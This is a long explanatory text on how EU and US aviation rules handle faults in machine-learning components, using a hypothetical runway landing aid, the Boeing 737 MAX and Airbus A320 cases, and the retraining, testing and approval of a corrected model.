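An airline can stop using the landing aid whenever it likes, but only an aviation authority can make other airlines stop. In Europe, two provisions of Part 21, the EU's rules on aircraft design and production, govern the process from scattered reports to a binding order. Point 21.A.3A sets out the manufacturer's duties to collect, report and investigate, and point 21.A.3B covers airworthiness directives.

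To see how they would work, suppose the authority has since approved a new version of the landing aid that can also be used at night. The fleet still flies 200,000 approaches a year, but 40,000 of them are now at night, and 4,000 of those are to wet runways. In the first three months, analysts find 3 undetected errors in 1,000 night approaches to wet runways and none in 9,000 to dry ones.

### From a report to a finding

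Under 21.A.3A, the company that holds the design approval must run a system for collecting and analysing reports of failures, errors, near misses and hazards, and must tell airlines how to submit reports. EASA suggests comparing failure rates with those assumed at certification. The landing aid's analysts find the cluster by making this comparison.

A separate law, Regulation 376/2014 on occurrence reporting, places duties on individual staff and airlines as well as manufacturers. EASA describes the two sets of duties as parallel, but a company can satisfy both through one reporting channel.

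| Step | Time limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot or other staff member reports | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the occurrence |
| The airline reports to its authority | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the occurrence |
| The manufacturer reports to EASA | 72 hours | Identifying a possible unsafe condition |
| The organisation sends its first findings | 30 days | Notification |
| The organisation sends its full analysis | 3 months, if possible | Notification |

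If the hazard is immediate and particularly significant, the manufacturer must tell the authority at once, by telephone if necessary. American manufacturers have 24 hours to report the kinds of failure listed in the FAA's rules.

The manufacturer's 72 hours begin only when it decides that a condition may be unsafe, and no rule limits how long that decision can take. The decision is often easy for a broken part but harder for a wrong output from a learned component, because the authority accepted about 2 undetected errors a year when it approved the landing aid. A manufacturer could treat each error in the cluster as one of those. The manufacturer should therefore decide before approval which results under the monitoring plan will count as a possible unsafe condition.

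After reporting, the manufacturer investigates and, within 30 days, should give its current view on whether the condition is unsafe, the cause if known, and any measures it has taken. If it considers the condition unsafe, it has to show either that the fleet can keep flying safely until the correction is in place or that immediate measures are needed. EASA warns against rushing the analysis to meet the three-month target without establishing the root cause.

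### When an error rate becomes an unsafe condition

EASA defines an unsafe condition mainly in terms of catastrophic and hazardous failures, which are events that could kill or seriously injure people, greatly reduce safety margins, or leave the crew unable to do their job reliably. Misplacing the runway is only a major failure, and with the initial cap at level C, most failures of learned components would seem to fall outside the definition.

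A note to the definition closes much of this gap. Less severe events can also count as an unsafe condition if they happen far more often than the safety objectives allow and could eventually lead to more serious events in particular operating environments. The finding for a learned component at level C will therefore usually depend on an error rate.

Three errors in 1,000 approaches is 300 times the landing aid's limit, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 60 times the limit. If the true rate were at the limit, the chance of 3 or more errors in 1,000 approaches would be about 1 in 6 million. Analysts picked out these conditions after seeing the errors, which makes a chance cluster more likely, but even if they had checked 1,000 such combinations, the chance of finding a cluster like this would be about 1 in 6,000.

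A directive also requires that the condition be likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. This requirement is easy to meet for a landing aid because every unit with the same model version has the same weights, whereas a badly maintained part may affect only one aircraft. Neither requirement depends on knowing the cause.

### How long the fleet may keep flying

EASA gives a method for judging how quickly airlines must correct a defect that could destroy an aircraft. It starts from a target of at most one catastrophe from airworthiness causes in 10 million flying hours. Three-quarters of this risk is for the basic design, and the remaining quarter is for defects discovered later. Assuming that an aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life and has ten such defects, the allowance for each is

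¼ × 10⁻⁷ × 60,000 / 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

If the defect causes catastrophes at a rate of *r* per hour, the average aircraft can fly for 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ / *r* hours before the correction.

| Catastrophes per flying hour | Average time to correct | At 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
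| Above 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None | Ground the aircraft |

The last row prevents an authority from accepting very dangerous flights merely because there will be few of them. A separate limit keeps the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet at or below 0.1 over the whole correction period. When the fleet has more than about 670 aircraft, this limit is the stricter one.

EASA has a similar chart for hazardous failures but none for major ones, so the landing aid's analysts have to estimate how often a misplaced runway would lead to a crash. Suppose they guess 1 in 1,000 for undetected errors on wet runways at night, and the average flight lasts two hours. The risk on those flights is then

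0.003 × 0.001 / 2 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is just below the level for grounding. Only 2% of the fleet's flights end in these conditions, so the average over all flights is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would allow 5,000 hours, or 20 months.

Twenty months is far too long. EASA asks for cautious assumptions, especially about failures that nobody notices at the time. At the upper end of the 95% interval, the error rate is nearly 9 in 1,000, and the risk on the affected flights is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than twice the level for grounding. EASA also calls the calculated time a theoretical maximum and does not want it used to avoid a quicker correction that would cause little expense or disruption. Here the authority can remove the risk without grounding any aircraft, because crews can land without the aid.

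### What the authority can order

| Action | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted conditions | Most approaches keep the aid | It works only if the new limits contain the problem |
| Disable the function | It works even if nobody knows the cause | Every approach loses the aid |
| Restore an earlier model | Airlines keep a function with a known record | The old model may have faults that the new one corrected |
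| Ground the aircraft | It removes the risk when crews cannot fly safely without the function | It stops all flights, including safe ones |

Forbidding the aid only on wet runways at night would affect just 4,000 approaches a year, but the evidence that it is safe on dry runways at night is weak. It made no errors in 9,000 such approaches, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000, or 33 times the limit. Reflected runway lights might also be causing the errors, and a dry but polished surface could reflect them too. Crews also may not know that a runway is wet if the latest report is an hour old.

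It would be better to forbid all use of the aid at night at first, even though this would mean giving up 40,000 approaches a year, and relax the rule once investigators understand the errors. The aid can calculate the height of the sun from the time and the aircraft's position, so a later software update could enforce the rule automatically.

Restoring the daytime model would have the same effect at night. It would be the better choice if training for night approaches had also made the model worse by day, which analysts could test by running both versions on recorded daytime images. Disabling the aid completely would make sense if errors had also begun to appear by day. Grounding all 110 or so aircraft would be hard to justify unless the aid steered through the autopilot and crews could not switch it off.

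The manufacturer proposes the action, EASA approves it, and the manufacturer sends instructions to the airlines. A directive must then contain at least five things, which for the landing aid might be:

- **Unsafe condition:** the aid may show the runway in the wrong place at night.
- **Affected aircraft:** all aircraft with the night version of the model.
- **Required action:** amend the flight manual to forbid use at night, and tell all crews.
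- **Compliance time:** before the next night flight.
- **Entry into force:** the following day.

Once the directive is in force, anyone operating an affected aircraft must comply with it unless the authority has agreed to an exception. The FAA applies a similar test when it issues directives under Part 39 of its regulations. For air traffic services, the national authority can instead issue a safety directive to the provider.

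### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two cases that did not involve machine learning show how much the choice of corrective action matters. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had reported that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down.

The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. Airlines had three days to add a procedure to the flight manual for stopping the unwanted nose-down commands. The software stayed in service while Boeing worked on a correction, so safety depended on crews recognising the problem and following the procedure.

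The FAA then estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It expected the fleet to reach about 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the US House transportation committee, made the estimate public in December 2019 and noted that it assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

If each aircraft flew 60,000 hours, 15 crashes would be a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. EASA's table would allow about a year to correct a defect with that rate. The FAA used its own method, but by EASA's table, a prediction of 15 crashes could still allow months of further flying.

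On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. As the procedure required, the crew had cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but they could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed. China grounded the type the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not let it return to service for 20 months.

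By then the fleet had made about 500,000 flights. If these lasted two and a half hours on average, the two crashes give a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, about 30 times the rate implied by the FAA's estimate. At that crash rate, EASA's table would allow 11 days for corrective action. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but even the low end of the 95% interval is more than three times the rate implied by the FAA's estimate.

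The landing aid's calculation has the same weakness. If 1 undetected error in 100 led to a crash instead of 1 in 1,000, the risk would be ten times higher, and nobody could learn this from fleet data before a crash. Taking the aid out of use at night is therefore safer than warning crews to check it carefully.

### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

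The airline's technicians traced the event to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. In an alert sent to airlines on 28 November and quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus blamed a vulnerability to solar flares in computers running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to break up the aircraft.

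EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) followed on the same day, without the usual full consultation. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. The FAA issued its own emergency directive at the same time.

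Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed work on 1 December. The correction was quick because it mostly meant reverting to the previous software version, L103+. This took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the work takes three hours per aircraft and that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register are affected.

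The authorities did not have to prove the cause before ordering corrective action, and the directive describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". They had one event with minor injuries, a plausible way such an event could lead to a catastrophe, and a replacement that had already flown safely. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026 after a public consultation, clarifies which computers it covers and allows airlines to install suitable newer ones.

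The order was fast, but the affected aircraft kept flying for the 29 days between the event and the directive. Some of that time went into finding out whether the problem was one faulty computer or a weakness in the design.

### Finding the cause in a trained model

No known airworthiness directive concerns a learned component. This says little about their safety, since confirmed examples in service are so hard to find.

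When a machine-learning system goes wrong, investigators will probably find the cause harder to establish than in the A320 case. Engineers there could compare L104 with the previous version and focus on what had changed. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection against corrupted data. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, calls this a guess because the investigation was still open and Airbus had released no further details, but it is specific enough for somebody with the code to check.

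Retraining the landing aid's network for night approaches may have changed every weight, so comparing the two versions would not identify the cause of the error. Replaying the recorded images with the reflections removed can show which reflections trigger the error, but not whether the cause is too few images of wet runways, wrong labels or something in the training procedure. The permanent correction depends on which of these is the cause.

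It may also be unclear who should look for the cause. Thales made the A320's computer but said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). For the landing aid, one company might have supplied a pre-trained network, another the images and a third the labels. The manufacturer therefore needs contracts that give it access to all three companies' records.

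The problem's limits are also harder to define. EASA could identify the affected A320s by computer part number and aircraft configuration. Every aircraft with the landing aid's night model is affected, but only in some conditions, which investigators are trying to find.

These difficulties make a fast, reversible response more valuable. The manufacturer should keep the previous model approved, compatible with the current aircraft and ready to install, because going back to it does not require anyone to understand the new model's error. Going back will not help if the flaw is in the first version, or if a change in the world since then misleads both models, as new pavement beside a runway could.

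### What the EU's AI Act adds

Under Article 108 of the AI Act, the EU must take into account the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 in its aviation rules. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The duties most like continuing airworthiness are in a different chapter. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Neither applies directly to the landing aid, and Article 108 does not carry them over. They still have some indirect influence because Section 2 requires risk management to use post-market monitoring data and requires logs that make this monitoring possible.

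The absence of Article 73 matters little for aviation, because its general time limit is 15 days, while aviation's limit for a possible unsafe condition is 72 hours. Article 72 would add more, because 21.A.3A relies on reports of events, and a learned component can gradually get worse without any event that a crew would report. EASA's objectives for continuous safety assessment would fill this gap if they became binding. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking, lists the regulation that contains Part 21 among those EASA intends to amend.

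The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The delay has little direct effect on the landing aid, whose AI-specific duties will come from EASA's own rules. It also leaves 21.A.3A and 21.A.3B unchanged, so a manufacturer that finds a cluster of errors must already report it if the condition may be unsafe.

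## Changing the training requirements and approving the revised model

A directive that forbids using the landing aid at night protects crews, but the model would make the same errors if airlines used it at night again. To restore night use, the developer has to find and change the requirement that allowed the fault, retrain the network and get the new version approved. Just adding training images of the places where the errors happened might remove those errors but leave the gap in the requirements.

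### From the finding to the requirement

EASA's objectives in Issue 2 cover every stage of development, so engineers can use them as a list of places to look. Codes beginning with DA are for requirements, DM for data, LM for learning, IMP for installation on the onboard computer, IS for security and CM for configuration management. The draft Issue 3 renumbers at least some of the objectives.

| Finding | Typical evidence | Objectives to revisit | Usual correction |
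|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD lacks a parameter | The errors share a condition that nobody listed | DA-03, DA-07, DM-08 | Add the parameter and its range |
| Data are thin | The ODD includes the condition, but few images show it | DA-04, DM-01, DM-07 | Set a minimum for the condition and collect more |
| Labels are wrong | Similar training images have misplaced corners | DA-04, DM-02-SL, DM-07 | Change the labelling method and relabel |
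| A metric hid the fault | The average passes, but one condition fails by itself | SA-01, LM-02, LM-09 | Set a limit for each condition |
| Robustness is low | Slight noise or blur moves the output a long way | LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 | Train and test on disturbed images |
| Trained and installed models differ | One image gives different positions on the two computers | IMP-04, IMP-06 to IMP-08 | Correct the conversion |
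| A security control failed | A file's fingerprint is wrong or its source is unknown | IS-01 to IS-03, CM-01 | Repair the control and remove suspect data |

A replaced file or a faulty conversion can cause wrong outputs even if the training was sound. Engineers should rule these out first by checking the fingerprints and replaying the recorded images on a development computer. If neither is the cause, they can examine the labels, count the training images in the affected condition and recalculate the old test results for that condition.

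This work depends on old records. A developer who kept only the finished weights could not, for example, count how many training images show wet runways. EASA expects developers to trace each data set to its source, be able to repeat every processing step, and keep the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control.

### Why the landing aid failed on wet runways at night

Fleet analysts found 3 undetected errors in 1,000 night approaches to wet runways. If the monitor caught another 5, the network made 8 errors in 1,000 approaches, which is 40 times its limit of 2 in 10,000.

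The files on board match the approved versions, and the trained network gives the same wrong answers on a development computer. In all 8 cases, a tall floodlight beside the runway had left a bright streak on the wet pavement. The network misidentified the streak as the runway's edge and shifted its estimate of the whole runway's position about 12 metres sideways. The estimated runway still had the normal width, so the monitor's width check did not detect the error. When engineers erase the streak from the images, the error disappears.

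Three rows of the table apply. The ODD listed darkness and wet surfaces but not lights beside the runway. Only 300 of the 500,000 training images contained such a streak, and in 20 of those, labellers had placed a runway corner on the streak. The final test included only 100 approaches to wet runways at night. A model that fails on 8 in 1,000 such approaches has a 45% chance of completing 100 without an error.

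To find out which fault matters most, engineers can correct them one at a time. They retrain the network with the labels corrected, and separately with 5,000 simulated images of streaks added. They train each version five times, because a single run might succeed by luck. On 2,000 simulated approaches, the current model makes 16 errors. The versions with corrected labels make 14 on average, and those with extra images make 2. The main cause is therefore the lack of images of streaks, provided the simulated streaks affect the network as real ones do.

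### New requirements and a new model

The developer can now change the requirements.

| | First night version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | No entry for lights beside the runway | Streaks up to 1.5 times as bright as the runway's edge lights |
| Training data | No minimum for wet runways at night | 10,000 images with streaks, from at least 60 airports |
| Labels | Drawn by hand | Calculated from surveyed runway corners and the aircraft's corrected position |
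| Test on wet runways at night | 100 approaches | 15,000 approaches without an error |
| Satellite position used by the monitor at night | Accurate to 3 metres | Accurate to 1 metre |

Under DA-03, engineers trace the new parameter to the conditions in the OD that produce it, such as floodlights and wet pavement. Experts review it under DA-07. EASA calls requirements like these derived, because they come from the learning process and may not follow from any higher-level requirement. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the developer must pass them to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment and work out how they affect that assessment.

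While the directive is in force, aircraft can collect the new images by recording night approaches with the display switched off. Simulated images can fill gaps in the training data, but EASA wants the test data to be real where possible.

The developer can train a new network from scratch or start from the old weights. The early layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges, so engineers often freeze those layers and retrain only the later ones. This keeps more of the old behaviour but does not guarantee that the network still gets every old case right. EASA discusses this technique as a way to adapt a model to a new task, and still applies nearly all of the learning assurance objectives.

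### How much testing is enough

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on wet runways at night is below 2 in 10,000, the developer needs about 15,000 independent approaches without an error. The fleet flies only 4,000 approaches a year in these conditions, so this would take nearly four years. If the model made one error, the number needed would rise to about 23,700, which would take about six years.

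Dry runways are much quicker to test because the fleet makes 36,000 night approaches to them each year, so 15,000 take five months. The developer could apply for approval on dry runways first and keep the ban for wet ones, but crews would then need a reliable way to tell whether a runway is wet.

Another option is to allow the network a higher error rate and require the monitor to catch more of its errors. Nine months of flying, or 3,000 approaches, without an error would show that the network's error rate on wet runways is below 1 in 1,000. To keep undetected errors below 1 in 100,000, the monitor would then have to catch 99% of errors instead of 95%. To show that it does, the monitor would have to be tested on 299 errors and catch them all. Simulation could supply that many errors if it reproduces real streaks well enough.

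The monitor needs an update in any case. With a satellite position accurate to 3 metres, a single comparison catches a 12-metre error only 63% of the time, which is close to the 5 out of 8 the monitor caught in service. A position accurate to 1 metre raises the rate to 99%.

Finally, safety engineers repeat the calculation for the whole system. The first night version, with 3 undetected errors in 1,000 approaches, would have produced 12 a year on wet runways. If the new network just meets its limit and the monitor catches 95% of its errors, the system would produce 0.04 undetected errors a year. The engineers also add the brightness of streaks to the monitoring plan, so that analysts will notice if airports install stronger floodlights.

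### What retraining can break

A new model can have a lower error rate and still fail where the old one worked. Suppose the developer runs both on a year of recorded approaches. The old model is wrong on 40 approaches and the new one on 30, including 12 that both get wrong. Retraining has corrected 28 errors and introduced 18. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 9% of the time, so the improvement might not be real. The 18 new errors may also occur at airports where crews have learned to trust the aid.

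Under LM-11, EASA asks developers to analyse this instability. It can come from a few changed training images, noise, wrong labels or the random starting weights.

Retraining can also mean that the developer needs new test data. EASA warns that changing the data or the training settings after a failed test may invalidate the test set. A model whose true error rate is exactly 2 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 15,000-approach test. If the developer tries ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To allow ten attempts and keep that chance at 5%, the test would need about 26,500 approaches. The developer can avoid this larger test by using the validation data to choose between versions and running the real test only on the final choice.

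The third hazard comes from using service data that the monitor has selected. Suppose the developer retrains the daytime model mainly on approaches that raised an alarm, because those are the easiest to find. The errors that the monitor already catches fall from 38 a year to 19, but the model still makes the 2 errors a year that the monitor misses.

The network's errors fall from 40 to 21 a year, but about 2 a year still reach the crew, as before. The monitor's catch rate has dropped from 95% to 90% because the remaining errors are harder to detect. A safety assessment that still used 95% would predict about 1 undetected error a year, half the true number.

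To avoid this, the developer should add the errors that analysts found by later comparison, together with a random sample of approaches that raised no alarm. If the sample contains 1% of those approaches, each one should count 100 times when engineers calculate an error rate. Otherwise, the flagged approaches will have far too much weight in that rate.

### Regression tests

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For the landing aid, these tests might include the following.

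| Test | What it can reveal | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every error on record | An old fault has returned | The new model gets all of them right |
| Run both models on 15,000 randomly chosen approaches | New errors in ordinary conditions | No new error above 10 metres |
| Compare both models in every pair of ODD conditions | One condition improved while another got worse | No condition exceeds its limit |
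| Train five times from different starting weights | The correction was luck | All five versions pass |
| Test once at airports that the training team has never used | The developer has tuned the model to old test data | The model passes the first time |
| Run the monitor on the new model's errors | The monitor suits only the old model | It catches at least 95% |
| Compare the trained and installed versions | The conversion changed the output | Positions agree to within 0.1 metres |

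The first test is weak by itself if the developer has added the recorded errors to the training data, because the network may have memorised them. Engineers should also vary the brightness and distance in those images and check that the network's answers stay correct.

The comparison of pairs follows from LM-16, under which EASA expects the evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This is far easier than covering every combination. Adding a bin for night and four for streak brightness to the ODD bins in the earlier coverage example gives about 121,000 combinations of all the parameters but only 586 pairs of bins. Darkness and wet pavement are one such pair, so the rule would have required a test of it, but EASA does not say how many approaches each pair needs. Testing every pair can still miss a fault that requires three conditions at once.

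Replaying 15,000 approaches requires only about 5 terabytes of stored images, which a manufacturer could easily keep. But even if the new model makes no new errors in the replay, it could still make them in service at a rate of up to 2 in 10,000 approaches, or 40 a year. Engineers should therefore also examine smaller changes. If the new model's estimate of the runway's position differs from the old model's by more than 5 metres on 30 of the approaches, they should find out why, even if no error has reached 10 metres.

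Replaying recorded flights works well for a landing aid that only displays information. If the aid steers the aircraft, a different model would have led the aircraft along a different path, and the camera would have recorded different images, so the developer also needs a simulator in which the model's output affects the flight.

### Who has to approve the change

Part 21 divides changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else affecting airworthiness, and an approved design organisation can usually approve it without EASA. Every other change is major and needs EASA's approval. Under EASA's guidance on classification, the revised night model is major because it changes the operating limits and because installing it would end an airworthiness directive. For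 air traffic systems, the service provider assesses the change and notifies its authority, which decides whether to review it.

A smaller update would be harder to classify. Suppose the developer adds images from five more airports to the daytime training data and changes nothing else. EASA's existing guidance treats a change to level C software as major if it alters the code deeply, for example when engineers rework it for a new processor. Retraining leaves the code unchanged but may change every weight. The weights determine nearly everything the network does, though a developer could argue that they are only parameter values. It would be wise to treat such updates as major until authorities have more experience with retrained models.

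Issue 2 does not settle what a developer must redo after retraining a model to correct an error. EASA lists which objectives apply again after four kinds of change: a new place of use, a new function, new development tools and a new onboard computer. This kind of retraining is not on the list. Where nothing relevant has changed, the developer can rely on the old evidence. EASA introduces these cases by remarking that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted", but does not explain why.

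The revised night model adds ODD parameters and changes the data requirements, so its developer should expect to satisfy nearly every objective again, as for a new function, even though the landing aid still does the same job. A new place of use, such as another airport, seems the closest case, but there EASA expects neither change.

### Why the model may not learn in service

EASA says it will not accept applications that learn during operation "at this stage", and under LM-02 the applicant should confirm that the system cannot do so. This rules out a landing aid that adjusts its own weights, although such a system might have adapted to the floodlights after a few wet nights. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that learning should happen offline, with updates going through "controlled and documented change processes".

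The ban makes sense for the landing aid because all the test evidence applies to one set of weights. If each of about 110 aircraft learned separately, there would soon be 110 different models, each used for about 1,800 approaches a year. One aircraft would need about eight years to fly 15,000 approaches, and its model would keep changing during that time. The aircraft also has no reliable source of correct answers to learn from in flight. If it learned from the satellite position, somebody who spoofed the signal could teach it the wrong position.

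The FAA's roadmap leaves more room for models that keep learning in operation. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, nobody could qualify every generation of such a model, so qualification would have to focus on the learning mechanism instead. For the landing aid, that would mean proving that no sequence of approaches could train the network to behave dangerously, which looks much harder than testing one fixed model.

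### The case for faster approval

Slow approval makes flying less safe if the fleet keeps using the old model. If a new version would cut undetected errors from 2 a year to 1, a delay of 18 months means 1.5 extra errors. But one bad update can easily cancel the benefit of a better model. The first night version produced 3 undetected errors in three months, as many as the better model would prevent in three years.

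Some of the delay is avoidable. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get certain changes, including retraining, authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. They then do not need to make a new submission for those changes, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025).

A similar plan for the landing aid could keep the network's structure, the ODD, the sources of new images and the regression tests fixed. The developer could then retrain the network with images from new airports and install it if it passed the tests. The correction for wet runways at night would fall outside the plan because it changes the ODD. The plan would depend on the quality of its tests, so an authority should first watch the developer go through several ordinary approvals with the same tests.

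*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating many of the certification checks to save time. The method covers level D systems whose models stay fixed in operation. Software tests the data, the model's performance and its robustness, and people review matters such as usability. The method converts the results to scores out of 100 and takes their weighted average.

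They tried it on Air Sight, an experimental system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft.

| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Total | 74.7 | |

On their scale, 74.7 means "moderate assurance", and they conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D. The weighted average hides weak areas, just as an average over the ODD does. Monitoring after certification scored 55, which would count as "insufficient" on the same scale. Even if quality assurance had scored zero, the total would have been 64.2, or "limited assurance". Requiring a minimum score for each process would be safer.

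Sridhar and colleagues would require recertification if accuracy fell below a threshold, the data distribution or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%, operating conditions changed substantially, or the developer changed how the system handles uncertainty. The 30% limit would be far too loose for the landing aid if analysts measured it as a share of approaches. Night approaches to wet runways are 2% of all approaches, but the first night version would have produced 12 undetected errors a year on them.

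Sridhar and colleagues also tested the detector on images with added random noise. It found 75% of the vehicles, and 79% of its detections were correct. They call the performance loss minimal but give no corresponding figures for the clean images. They did not retrain the model and approve it again, and they acknowledge that Air Sight lacked a structured process for updates after certification.

The Witwatersrand paper covers more of the life cycle but has less practical evidence. It proposes adding dataset validation, repeated verification, drift detection and oversight of retraining to the existing certification process. The framework is conceptual and draws on published standards, earlier research and interviews with six specialists. The interviewees stressed the lack of oversight after deployment, and one suggested a continuing "assurance auditor". The interviews are useful evidence that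 practitioners see a gap, but interviews with six people chosen through professional networks cannot establish that the framework would fill it.

The two proposals could complement each other. Sridhar and colleagues showed that software can run many routine checks, which would help with the landing aid's regression tests. The Witwatersrand paper describes where such checks might fit after approval. Neither proposal shows that a developer can correct a certified model without creating new faults.

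ED-324, the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting, may eventually give developers a common method. In their August 2025 slides, the two organisations treat a deployed model like other software, which qualifies only if it is correct, although it may still have open problem reports (records of known faults that the developer has not yet corrected). On that view, a retrained model would presumably have to qualify again, but the slides give no procedure for changes after approval.

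The first issue will also leave out information security, so it will not help a developer whose model failed because of poisoned data. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security concerns by the end of 2026. The use cases planned to follow ED-324 might include a retrained model.
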